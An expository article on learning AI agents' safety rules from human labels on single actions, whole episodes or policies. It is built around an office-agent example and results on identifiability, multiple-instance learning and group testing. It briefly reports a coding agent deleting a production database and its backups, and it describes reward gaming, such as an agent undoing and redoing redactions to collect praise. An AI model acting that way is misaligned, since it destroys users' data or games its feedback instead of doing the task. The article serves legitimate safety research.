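# Which safety properties can be recovered from human labels on actions, episodes or policies

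## The problem: several safety rules can fit the same labels

An AI agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step, observing the situation and choosing an action each time. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains such agents with numerical rewards for what they should achieve and costs for what they should avoid. For many tasks, nobody can write down the costs in advance. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a self-driving car that leaves its lane. This is fine when the car is getting round an obstacle at low speed but not when it is on a clear road at high speed, so a fixed penalty for time spent outside the lane will be wrong in one of the two cases. A person who watches the drive can still say whether it was acceptable.

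Developers therefore collect such judgements, called labels, and try to infer the rule behind them. But two different rules can produce exactly the same labels, and then collecting more labels of the same kind can't show which rule is right. How often this happens, and how much it matters, depends largely on whether people judge single actions, complete runs of the agent, or its behaviour as a whole.

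### An office agent and five rules

Suppose an agent handles correspondence for a small firm. It can read a client file, redact the personal details in it, send an email, delete a backup, or ask a human for approval. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as which files are open, whether the backup still exists and who the client is. One action in one state is a *step*. An *episode* is one complete run, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, H. Many papers call the record of an episode a trajectory. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy and the chance events in the environment together determine how likely each episode is.

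A *safety property*, or safety rule, separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Here are five that the firm might have in mind.

1. Never delete a backup.
2. Never send an email after reading a client file without redacting the file in between.
3. Send at most three emails per episode.
4. Delete a backup in at most one episode in 1,000.
5. Whether the agent asks for approval must not depend on the client's nationality.

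Rule (1) is realistic. According to the OECD's AI incident register entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted a rental-management platform's production database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

The five rules differ in how much behaviour one has to see to catch a breach. A single step is enough for rule (1). Rule (2) depends on the order of several steps, and rule (3) depends on a count over the episode. No single episode can break rule (4), because one deletion is within the allowance; only the rate over many episodes can. Rule (5) is a *relational property*, which means it compares several episodes of one policy. An agent that asks for approval before writing to a Brazilian client has done nothing wrong in that episode. The breach appears only when that episode is compared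 with one in which the agent wrote to a German client without asking.

Engineers usually write such rules as costs. A *cost* is a number that measures how much a step counts against safety, and a *constraint* is a ban or a limit on cost. For rule (1), each deletion costs 1 and the limit is 0. For rule (3), each email costs 1 and the limit is 3. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form, in which the limit applies to the expected total cost, an average over all the episodes a policy can produce. An agent that sends no emails in nine episodes and thirty in the tenth averages three per episode, so it meets the average limit but badly breaks rule (3). The survey calls a constraint hard when the limit equals the lowest cost any episode can have, as in rule (1), and soft when the limit is higher, so that low-cost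 episodes can offset high-cost ones.

Rule (4) fits another form, which Low and colleagues use. This form requires the probability that an episode is acceptable to be at least d. In rule (4), "acceptable" means "no backup deleted", and d is 0.999.

Some rules cannot be expressed as rewards on individual steps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that certain sets of acceptable behaviours cannot be picked out by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current step and not on the history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the task "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right both earn the maximum, then left and right are both optimal in every state, so a policy that switches between them also earns the maximum. The same argument shows that no Markov reward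 can express rule (5). Always asking for approval obeys the rule, and so does never asking. Any Markov reward that makes both policies optimal makes asking and not asking equally good for every client, so an agent that asks only about Brazilians is also optimal.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies human feedback along nine dimensions. One dimension is how much behaviour the feedback covers, which can be a single state or action, a segment, an episode, or the entire behaviour. The owner of a household robot might mark individual actions in an app, compare today's folding of the laundry with last week's, or remark "I have no complaints about your work". A *step label* judges one action, an *episode label* one complete run, and a *policy label* the behaviour as a whole. Segments lie between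 steps and episodes, and Metz and colleagues treat the whole dimension as a spectrum.

Step and episode labels are both in daily use for language-model agents. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve or refuse actions one at a time through permission prompts. *StepGuard* (2026) prompts an automated judge for both kinds of label. One prompt asks whether a single action is safe, for instance whether it stays within the authorised scope. The other asks whether a whole run was safe and, if not, which step was the first or main cause. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), a run is unsafe if at least one executed action violates a criterion. Actions that the agent only proposed, or that were blocked, do not count. A fixed rule like this, which derives the episode label from the steps, is called an *aggregation rule*.

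### When two rules give the same labels

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition that everything else here depends on. The paper defines it for reward functions, but it works for any set of candidate rules.

We can treat a source of labels as a function f that maps the true rule R to f(R), everything the source would reveal about R given unlimited labels. If the labellers make random mistakes, f(R) is a probability distribution over labels, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Two rules R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂). Skalse and colleagues call this grouping of the candidate rules the *invariance partition* of f. With unlimited labels, a learner can find out which group contains the true rule, but it can't distinguish between rules within that group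 because they would all produce the same data. A rule is *identifiable* from a source when it is alone in its group.

For the office agent, rule (1) forbids deleting a backup. A stricter lockdown rule also forbids sending email while a backup is missing, and a cautious firm might well want this second rule. Suppose that every episode starts with the backup in place, that only the agent can remove it, and that people label a whole episode unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. If the agent sends an email while the backup is missing, it must have deleted the backup earlier in the same episode, so the episode is already unsafe under rule (1). The two rules therefore agree on every possible episode, and no number of episode labels can distinguish them.

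Step labels separate the two rules with a single example. If the agent sends an email after the backup is gone, rule (1) allows that step but the lockdown rule forbids it.

This gives a way to rank sources. Skalse and colleagues call f *no more ambiguous than* g if any two rules with the same f also have the same g. If the converse fails, f is strictly less ambiguous. They prove that f is no more ambiguous than g whenever g's output can be computed from f's. An episode label can be computed from the step labels by checking whether any step is unsafe. Under this aggregation rule, step labels are therefore at least as informative as episode labels, and the lockdown example shows that they are strictly more so. The same result implies that no processing of episode labels can restore a distinction that the labels lack.

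Step labels ranked above episode labels because the episode label was a function of the step labels. Without that condition, episode labels can separate rules that step labels cannot. Suppose the person who labels steps sees only the current screen, and compare rule (3) with a variant that allows four emails. No single email looks objectionable, so every email gets the label "safe" under both rules. A person who judges the whole episode can tell the rules apart from an episode with exactly four emails. If the candidates are rule (1), the lockdown rule and the two email limits, step labels separate the first two and episode labels separate the email limits, so neither source ranks above the other.

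Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources of reward data leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone, as the four candidates illustrate. They caution that most of the usual sources seem to leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same, so combining them may help less than one would hope. They expect more from collecting data in several environments.

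A ranking does not show how bad the remaining ambiguity is. A group of rules that limit emails to three or four is less worrying than a group containing both a ban on deleting backups and a rule that permits it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difference by a group's *diameter*, the greatest distance between any two of its members on a chosen scale. The scale has to be chosen separately, based on what the learned rule is for.

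### Recovering the rule, predicting labels, finding a safe policy

Someone who collects labels may want to recover the rule itself, predict the labels that people would give to new behaviour, or find a safe policy. Skalse and Abate make a related distinction for learning from demonstrations. A developer who wants to understand an expert needs to infer the expert's real preferences, but one who only wants to copy the expert does not.

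Recovering the rule is the most demanding aim because the true rule must be the only member of its group. Predicting labels is much easier, since all rules in a group give the same labels by definition. A learner with unlimited data therefore predicts correctly whichever member of the true rule's group it picks. The firm that cannot choose between rule (1) and the lockdown rule will still predict every episode label without error.

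The same framework covers finding a safe policy. Let g be the function that takes a rule and returns the policies that satisfy it. Ambiguity in the labels does no harm if any two rules with the same f also have the same g. This is again the "no more ambiguous than" relation, with an application in place of the second source. The condition holds in the example because rule (1) and the lockdown rule classify the same episodes as unsafe, so the same policies never produce an unsafe episode under either rule. Skalse and colleagues find a similar result for rewards, where many kinds of data suffice to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment even though they do not uniquely determine the reward. Recent work still proceeds in this order. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first works out which rewards produce the same comparisons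 and then studies what can be guaranteed despite the ambiguity.

The firm may be able to find a safe policy even when prediction fails. An agent that does nothing but ask for approval, whoever the client is, obeys all five rules, and the firm can know this without any labels, but the agent gets no work done. To find a policy that is safe and still does its job, the firm has to know roughly where the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is, at least near the behaviour it wants.

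Low and colleagues' experiments show that a method can achieve some of these aims without achieving others. Their method, TraCeS, learns from accept-or-reject labels on episodes, or on the opening parts of episodes, without being given the costs or the limit behind the labels. It estimates the probability that an episode has stayed within the limit by multiplying one factor per step, each between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of a step's factor then serves as that step's cost, and a standard algorithm trains a policy to keep the total low. They tested it on 12 simulated control tasks, with labels generated from the simulator's hidden cost and a limit of 25. On the eight tasks in their main results, the trained policies had average costs between 11.3 and 24.1. A simpler method that was also given neither the costs nor the limit exceeded the limit on five of the eight, although it used more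 labels on all of them. TraCeS also predicted acceptance well for a simulated two-legged walker, where the estimated probability stayed high below the limit and fell steeply above it.

Yet Low and colleagues rightly say they do not claim "identifiable recovery" of the hidden costs. The costs that TraCeS learns tend to peak near the step at which the running total crosses the limit. Rule (3) shows why such a pattern can be good enough. One scheme assigns a cost of 1 to every email and sets the limit at 3. Another assigns a cost of 1 to each email after the third and sets the limit at 0. Both reject exactly the same episodes, but only the first assigns any cost to the first three emails. Either scheme works for training an agent in that office, but the second would mislead a manager who wants to know whether emails are costly in themselves.

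The agreement between the aims also depends on the environment staying the same, and offices change more often than simulators do. Suppose an administrator removes the backup overnight, before the agent starts work, and the agent then sends an email. The episode is safe under rule (1) but unsafe under the lockdown rule. The ambiguity was harmless while every episode began with a backup, but now it produces wrong predictions and possibly an unsafe policy. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for rewards. For a wide class of data sources, a reward that fits the data perfectly in one environment can have any expected value in a second environment for the actions whose consequences differ there. The theorem requires rewards that may depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, so it does not apply to every setting. The backup example does not need that assumption.

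### Ambiguity and shortage of data

The discussion so far has assumed unlimited labels, but real data sets are finite. A firm that cannot tell two rules apart may have too few labels, or the rules may fit the same labels however many it collects. These two problems look the same to the firm but need different remedies.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, includes a scenario in which a file-management assistant may list files for clean-up but may not remove any without explicit confirmation. Applied to the office, this becomes "never delete a backup without approval", a realistic rival to rule (1). The two rules differ only in episodes where the agent asks for approval, gets it and then deletes the backup. If one episode in 10,000 goes like this, the chance of finding at least one among 1,000 labelled episodes is about 10 per cent, and the firm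 will probably see no difference between the rules. More labels can fix this shortage of cases, since the chance rises to 95 per cent with 30,000 labelled episodes.

Suppose instead that the agent never asks before it deletes. Then no episode will separate the two rules, and thirty million labels will distinguish them no better than thirty thousand. The function f includes both which episodes people see and the question they answer about them. If *coverage*, meaning how well the labelled data include the states and actions that matter, is poor, the rules can remain ambiguous even with unlimited data and a label perfectly suited to the rule. Making the agent ask for approval in some test episodes would fix this.

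Better statistical methods do not help either when the ambiguity lies in f. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, when rewards are inferred from expert behaviour, no estimator that uses only those data can distinguish two rewards that give the data the same distribution. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for comparisons by people who do not always pay attention. For any proposed reward and any assumed degree of attention, some pattern of default answers reproduces the observed choices exactly. Neither a larger model nor a Bayesian prior (a starting assumption about which rewards are likely) can resolve this ambiguity on its own.

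Lapses of attention occur in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, but the company also reads the figure as a sign that review can become habitual. If a person approved everything, f would have the same output for every rule, and all candidates would fall into one group. f must therefore describe what labellers actually do, and the guarantees of Skalse and colleagues hold only if the learner has modelled it correctly.

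A learning algorithm will still return some rule, usually the simplest that fits or whichever its design favours. Skalse and Abate show that this built-in preference does not make the choice safe. If an application needs the right answer whatever the true rule is, choosing one of the rules that fit is safe only if all of them would have served equally well. Shortening the list of candidate rules can help, because it never adds ambiguity and often removes some. Researchers who infer constraints from expert behaviour rely on this. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, so algorithms in that field typically assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraint. Similarly, if the office manager can use the firm's own handbook to rule out a lockdown policy, episode labels are enough to separate rule (1) from the other remaining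 rules, provided the agent's episodes include the cases in which the remaining rules disagree.

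## Labels on single actions

A learner that receives step labels stores each "safe" or "unsafe" label with its state and action, then fits a classifier, a function that labels any state-action pair safe or unsafe. Rule (1), the ban on deleting backups, is easy to infer because the labeller always marks "delete the backup" unsafe and everything else safe. If labellers make random mistakes less than half the time, the majority label for each pair is still likely to be right, given enough repeated labels.

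The labels identify the rule only on the state-action pairs they cover. Suppose the office has 200 possible states and the agent has five actions, which makes 1,000 pairs, and people have labelled 990 of them. Each of the other ten could be safe or unsafe, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules fit the labels. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) makes the general point that if safety follows no regular pattern, nobody can infer it for an unlabelled pair.

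### From labelled pairs to unlabelled ones

To go further, the learner has to assume that similar state-action pairs have similar labels. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) makes this assumption by fixing a class of candidate rules in advance. The candidates that agree with every label so far form the *version space*. A state is in the *region of disagreement* for an action if two candidates in the version space label that action differently in that state. Outside this region, the learner can infer the label without asking.

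Suppose the office agent finds files that nobody has named as backups, and the learner uses the number of client records in each file to predict whether deleting it is safe. Its candidate rules all have the form "deleting a file is unsafe if it holds more than c records". People have marked deletion safe for files with 10 and 20 records and unsafe for files with 800 and 900. Every c from 20 to 799 fits these labels, so they don't determine whether deleting a file with 300 records is safe. If the learner can choose which files people label, it can pick one near the middle of the remaining gap each time and find c with at most ten more labels, provided that files of the right sizes turn up.

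Numerical scores would narrow the gap faster than safe-or-unsafe labels. If harm rose in a straight line with the number of records, two accurate scores would fix the line and the point where it crosses from safe to unsafe. Bennett and colleagues give an example in which the region of disagreement is far smaller with scores than with labels, even though only the scores contain random errors. They still use binary labels because people find them more natural to give.

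The assumption can also be wrong. A file with five records might be the only backup of the firm's five largest accounts. All the surviving candidates classify deleting it as safe, so the learner doesn't request a label.

### Three things a step label may mean

So far "unsafe" has had one fixed meaning. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, distinguish three things a person might mean by feedback on a step:

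- **Immediate reward**, R(s, a): how good or bad action a is in state s, leaving aside what happens later.
- **Advantage**, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s): how the action compares with the agent's usual behaviour. Q is the expected total reward if the agent takes this action and then carries on as usual. V is the expected total if it behaves as usual from the start.
- **Agreement with the wanted policy**: 1 if the action is the one the person wants in that state, and 0 otherwise.

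These can differ for a single step of the office agent. Suppose the disk is full and the agent has three options. It can delete the backup. It can start a clean-up script, which does no immediate harm but later deletes the backup in three cases out of ten. Or it can ask for approval, as the firm wants, and a colleague then frees some space safely. If losing the backup has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, Q is −1 for deleting, −0.3 for the script and 0 for asking.

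Before training, the agent deletes the backup 80 per cent of the time and starts the script the other 20 per cent, so V is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.86. After training, it asks 90 per cent of the time and starts the script the other 10 per cent, so V is −0.03.

| Action | Immediate reward | Advantage before training | Advantage after training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backup | −1 | −0.14 | −0.97 | 0 |
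| Start the script | 0 | +0.56 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Ask for approval | 0 | +0.86 | +0.03 | 1 |

Before training, starting the script is harmless judged by its immediate reward, a clear improvement judged by its advantage, and wrong judged by the firm's wishes. After training, its advantage is negative, although the script is as risky as before. If the agent always deleted the backup, V would be −1 and the advantage of deleting would be 0, so a labeller who compared each action only with the agent's usual behaviour would not object to the deletion.

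Even with unlimited labels, each of the three readings leaves something different ambiguous. Agreement labels can reveal the wanted policy but not the losses behind it. Deleting the backup and starting the script both get 0, so the labels don't show that one is worse. Advantage labels rank the two, but they can't show at which step the harm happens. If the firm counted an expected loss of 0.3 when the script starts, instead of a full loss of 1 when the backup disappears, every advantage in the table would stay the same. Labels for immediate harm show where it happens, but the learner then has to work out that starting the script can lead to that harm.

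### What people mean in practice

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 online participants to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. Each dog made one move, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The researchers added up each person's responses around a six-step loop that follows the path and returns through the garden. For 36 of the 39, the total was positive. A dog that maximised this total would keep walking the loop and never enter the house, so most participants can't have meant their responses as rewards to be added up.

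Participants meant different things by their feedback. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, which matches the agreement reading. Another 17 rewarded any permissible move, including a step along the path away from the house. Only one participant's responses suited a learner that maximises reward. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) found the same strong tendency to use feedback as a signal in three sets of experiments, including one in which people trained learning algorithms interactively.

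The split between the two groups of 17 is probably the more important finding for safety labels. One group judged whether a move was the right one, and the other judged something closer to whether it was allowed. If a firm pools both kinds of answer, a harmless detour will look unsafe about half the time. These participants were teaching a task, though, and people might disagree less if asked only about safety.

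The advantage reading has experimental support too. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge the same action differently after seeing different earlier behaviour. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. "Bad" dogs walked straight through the green squares, "alright" dogs avoided them but took a detour, and "good" dogs took the shortest route that avoided them. The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of all three.

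Each participant then watched three episodes and rated every move from −50 to 50. The first two episodes showed bad behaviour in the improving condition, alright behaviour in the steady condition and good behaviour in the degrading condition. The third showed the "alright" route in every condition, and the researchers compared ratings of its first move across conditions.

| Condition | Mean rating | Median rating |
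|---|---|---|
| Improving (bad, then alright) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady (alright throughout) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading (good, then alright) | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving condition differed significantly from the steady and degrading conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other. Whether people praised or punished the move therefore depended on what the dog had done before. Some of the effect may come from telling participants in advance that their dog was "bad" or "good". The paper does not report how many people took part.

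MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that advantage is a good model of human feedback. Ratings in the improving condition fit that model well. In the steady condition, the dog repeats its usual move, so the advantage is about zero, but the median rating was −23.5. Those participants seem to have compared the move with the shortest route, which is closer to the agreement reading. People probably judge actions by a mix of advantage and agreement.

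A fixed classifier is unreliable when labels depend on the agent's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues show that labellers who judge actions by their advantage will praise a second-best action while the agent is behaving badly and punish the same action once the agent has improved, as with the clean-up script. If the firm pools labels from before and after training, it will have contradictory labels for the same state-action pair. Extra labels won't resolve the contradiction unless the firm also records which version of the agent each labeller was watching.

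### Learning algorithms under each reading

Shah and colleagues analysed how four algorithms behave when they receive each kind of feedback. TAMER learns to predict the person's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, on the assumption that the person has already taken the future into account. Q-learning treats feedback as immediate reward and adds it up over time. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues designed for advantage feedback, adjusts the policy directly after each response. E-COACH, Shah and colleagues' variant of COACH, gives less weight to feedback later in an episode, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

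| Algorithm | Immediate reward | Advantage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| COACH | Can settle on a poor policy when γ < 1 | Should converge | Can settle on a poor policy when γ < 1 |
| TAMER | Can learn a bad policy | Unresolved | Works with enough exploration |
| Q-learning | Converges to the best policy | Unresolved | Converges to the wanted policy |

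The full-disk example shows why TAMER fails on immediate rewards. Starting the script and asking for approval both score 0, so TAMER ranks them equally. COACH fails because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In Shah and colleagues' example, one route gives a reward of about 10 immediately, and another gives about 4 followed by about 10. The slower route is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH would choose it for any γ.

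The proofs for E-COACH assume that the person gives consistent feedback of one kind. They show convergence only to a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best policy overall. For agreement feedback, the theorem instead bounds the loss. A learned policy that differs by at most δ, on average, from one that is optimal for the feedback loses at most δ times the largest value at stake.

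The table's entry for Q-learning with agreement feedback seems to conflict with an earlier experiment. MacGlashan and colleagues simulated Q-learning on a small grid with feedback of +1 for each correct move and +5 for reaching the goal, and it performed badly because it learned to avoid finishing. Shah and colleagues prove that Q-learning succeeds with agreement feedback, but in their proof the desired policy collects 1 at every step forever, whereas on the grid the episode ends at the goal. A direct route takes nine moves and earns about 13, while an agent that steps back and forth and earns +1 on every second move can collect about 50, even with the experiment's γ of 0.99. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to tasks that end on success. For example, an office agent praised for every redaction could keep earning praise by undoing its redactions and making them again.

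COACH did best with simulated advantage feedback on the same grid. TAMER failed completely in 29 per cent of runs, and Q-learning still did badly after 100 episodes in 14 per cent of runs.

### Guarantees from binary step labels

All four algorithms learn by trying actions, including unsafe ones. Bennett and colleagues wanted an agent that never takes an unsafe action, even in training. Their method, SABRE, uses labels that people give between episodes.

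1. Find the policies that every surviving candidate rule counts as safe.
2. Using only those policies, train the agent to reach states where the candidates disagree about some action.
3. Run the agent, and ask people to label the disputed actions in the states it visited.
4. Remove the candidates that the new labels contradict, and repeat.
5. At the end, train the agent on its real task, again using only policies that all the surviving candidates count as safe.

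People label actions the agent could have taken as well as those it took. A labeller can mark "delete the backup" unsafe in a state where the agent did something else, so the firm learns that the deletion is unsafe without losing a backup.

Under the paper's assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action. With high probability it also returns a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best safe policy's. Ignoring smaller factors, the bound on the number of labels grows with H² log(1/ε), where H is the horizon, while the bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore triples the label bound but multiplies the episode bound by at least 100. In a small simulated task with four actions and five steps per episode, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and needed labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it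 encountered. A standard algorithm that ignored safety reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions.

SABRE does this by resolving disagreements only in states that safe policies are likely to reach, so it does not have to identify the whole rule.

The guarantee assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, that the labels contain no errors, and that the candidate class is not too flexible (it must have a finite VC dimension). Bennett and colleagues describe the first assumption as part of a major limitation. That assumption would fail if SABRE used the record-count rules. SABRE would then treat deleting the small file with the five largest accounts as safe, and its guarantee would no longer hold.

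SABRE also needs a policy that people already know to be safe in every state, such as "don't move" for a cleaning robot. Wachi and colleagues object that many situations have no such policy. A racing driver one metre from a brick wall at 100 km/h has no safe action. The office agent has the same problem once the clean-up script is running, if asking for approval doesn't stop the script. How serious this is depends partly on what the labels mean. If people mark only immediate harm as unsafe, starting the script counts as safe and the agent can reach a state with no safe action. If they also mark actions that lead to such states, the agent avoids them, but the labellers have to foresee the consequences.

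Wachi and colleagues' algorithm, LoBiSaRL, does this forecasting itself. It aims to keep every remaining step of an episode safe with high probability, and it tolerates random errors in the labels. However, it assumes that similar state-action pairs have similar safety features, that a known formula links those features to the probability of a "safe" label, and that a known cautious policy, such as driving a car at a low constant speed, changes the state only slightly at each step. These assumptions fit less well in an office where one command can erase a backup.

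*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires less of both the labeller and the model. A person only stops the robot when its run becomes unsafe. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a warning threshold from past cases, to guarantee that it flags a chosen share of unsafe states. It does not assume that the rule has a particular mathematical form. However, the guarantee does not limit false alarms. A warning system that flagged every state would also meet it, so the firm would still need to check how much safe behaviour the system blocks.

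### Single actions without their history

Take rule (2), which requires redaction between reading a client file and sending an email, and compare two episodes:

- read, redact, send
- redact, read, send

The two episodes contain the same three actions, but only "redact, read, send" breaks the rule. If the labeller and the learner see only the current action, each action gets the same label wherever it occurs. Marking "send" unsafe also forbids the acceptable episode, and marking it safe allows the breach. Labelling "read" or "redact" differently doesn't help, since both episodes contain those too, and neither does collecting more labels.

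Rule (2) becomes as easy to learn as rule (1) if the state also records whether the agent has read the file since last redacting it. "Send" is then unsafe if the agent has and safe if it hasn't. The labeller and the learner both need this information. If only the labeller has it, the learner receives contradictory labels for what looks like the same step and may treat them as labelling errors. If only the learner has it, the labels don't depend on it, so the learner can't learn the rule from them. Here the firm could add the information because it already knew the rule. It is harder to learn which parts of the history matter, or to label actions when the agent's screen or reasoning is partly hidden.

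Showing labellers more history need not bring back the problem from the dog experiment. The dog trainers' ratings shifted with behaviour in earlier episodes, whereas rule (2) depends on earlier steps in the same episode, so the firm can show labellers those steps and withhold earlier episodes. A running count of emails would also make rule (3) recoverable. Rules (4) and (5) concern many episodes, so they cannot be recovered from these labels however much the state records about the current episode.

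## One safe-or-unsafe verdict per episode

If an agent takes 500 steps per episode, labelling every action requires 500 labels, whereas someone who reviews the finished run can give a single verdict. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (Cheplygina, Tax and Loog, 2014) gives a similar example from medicine, where labelling a whole scan takes a radiologist far less work than labelling its individual pixels. But an unsafe verdict does not show which step was at fault.

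What we can learn from the verdicts depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose that an episode is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, that labellers never make mistakes and, for now, that the safety of a step depends only on the action. We can then work out exactly what can be inferred from the labels.

### Clearing and convicting actions

Every action in a safe episode is safe, while an unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe action. If all but one of the actions in an unsafe episode also appear in safe episodes, the remaining action must be unsafe.

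In this example, the office agent has only rule (1), which bans deleting backups. Each of the agent's five actions could be safe or unsafe, so there are 2⁵ = 32 candidate rules.

| Episode | Label | What follows | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| read, redact, send | safe | Reading, redacting and sending are safe | 4 |
| read, delete, ask | unsafe | Deleting or asking is unsafe, or both are | 3 |
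| read, ask, send | safe | Asking is safe, so deleting is unsafe | 1 |

No other method can get more out of the labels. To see why, take any action *a* that no safe episode clears and no unsafe episode convicts. Two rules fit all the labels but disagree about *a*:

- **The strict rule** counts every uncleared action as unsafe. Safe episodes contain only cleared actions, so they come out safe. Every unsafe episode contains a truly unsafe action, which no safe episode can have cleared, so it comes out unsafe.
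- **The lenient rule** counts every uncleared action except *a* as unsafe. Safe episodes again come out safe. An unsafe episode could come out safe only if *a* were its one uncleared action, but then the episode would have convicted *a*.

The proof works for any number of labels. Unlimited labels are enough to identify the whole rule if and only if every safe action occurs in some safe episode and every unsafe action occurs in some episode with no other unsafe action.

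Suppose the agent asks for approval in every episode where it deletes a backup, and in no others. However many labels the firm collects, three rules will fit them: deleting is unsafe, asking is unsafe, or both are. A learner that picks "asking is unsafe" could train the agent to delete backups without asking. The strict rule avoids this by forbidding both actions, but then the agent can't ask for approval, which is useful. It would help to run one test episode in which the agent asks for approval and otherwise takes only cleared actions. A safe verdict would show that asking is safe and deleting is unsafe, while an unsafe verdict would show that asking is unsafe.

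Statisticians call this kind of inference *group testing*. Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 as a way to test soldiers for syphilis using pooled blood samples. Here, an action corresponds to a soldier, an episode to a pool, and an unsafe verdict to a positive test. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the field. An algorithm called COMP produces the strict rule. *Group testing algorithms* (2013) describes the opposite choice, DD, which treats an item as fine unless it is proven defective.

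In one of Aldridge and colleagues' examples, five tests on seven items show that four items are not defective and two are. The seventh item appears in only one test, a positive one that also includes both known defective items, so the results don't show whether it is defective. COMP counts it as defective and DD does not. In general, COMP's only possible errors are false alarms, while DD's are missed defects. In a simulation with 500 items and 10 defects, COMP was the worst of five algorithms at finding the exact set of defective items. COMP is still probably the better default for safety, where a missed defect usually does more harm than a false alarm.

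### Rules that depend on the state

Most safety rules depend on the state as well as the action, so the labels must be used to identify safe and unsafe state-action pairs. The proof still holds, but the same labels support fewer conclusions. In the table, the agent asks for approval once after deleting the backup and once with the backup intact. If the state records whether the backup exists, these are different pairs. "Read, ask, send" then no longer shows that asking is safe while the backup is missing, so we can no longer infer from the labels that deletion is unsafe.

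An episode that ends immediately after the deletion would show that the deletion is unsafe. But if only the agent can remove the backup, no episode can show that a step taken while the backup is missing is safe. This is why episode labels could not separate rule (1) from the lockdown rule on emails. The strict rule would forbid even asking for approval in those states, which matters if a backup disappears for some other reason.

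The inference also requires the right aggregation rule. Suppose the firm also enforces rule (2), which requires redaction between reading a client file and sending an email. "Read, ask, send" is now unsafe. Since "read, redact, send" is safe, the method classifies reading and sending as safe, and so wrongly classifies asking for approval, the agent's most cautious action, as unsafe.

This mistake is sometimes visible in the data. If any-unsafe-step is the right aggregation rule, no unsafe episode can consist entirely of cleared actions. "Redact, read, send" would be such an episode under rule (2), as would an episode with four emails under rule (3), which allows three. If one appears in the data, either a label is wrong or the safety rule depends on order or amounts. Finding none doesn't prove that any-unsafe-step is the right rule.

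### Predicting verdicts without finding the unsafe step

In machine learning, this problem is called *multiple instance learning*. The learner sees labelled *bags* of *instances*, and a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. The idea comes from drug design, where a molecule can fold into several shapes and is active if at least one of them binds to the target. An experiment shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape is responsible.

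Long bags are not much of an obstacle to predicting the labels of new bags. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, prove that the number of labelled bags needed grows only logarithmically with bag size. Going from 100 steps per episode to 10,000 would only double a logarithmic factor. The result concerns the amount of data, and the computation can still be hard for some classes of rules.

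Bag labels are not always enough, however, to learn to classify single instances. Sabato and Tishby give a counterexample in which every bag contains one positive and one negative instance. Every bag is then positive, so the labels provide no way to distinguish the two kinds of instance. Similarly, if an office agent deletes a backup in every episode, every episode is labeled unsafe, and the labels can't establish that any of its other actions are safe.

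Cheplygina and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of learning from bags, which lists no method that trains on labelled bags and classifies single instances without strong assumptions. Some methods assume that neighbouring instances tend to share a label, and others need to know what fraction of each bag is positive. A firm could supply that fraction by asking reviewers roughly how much of a run was unsafe.

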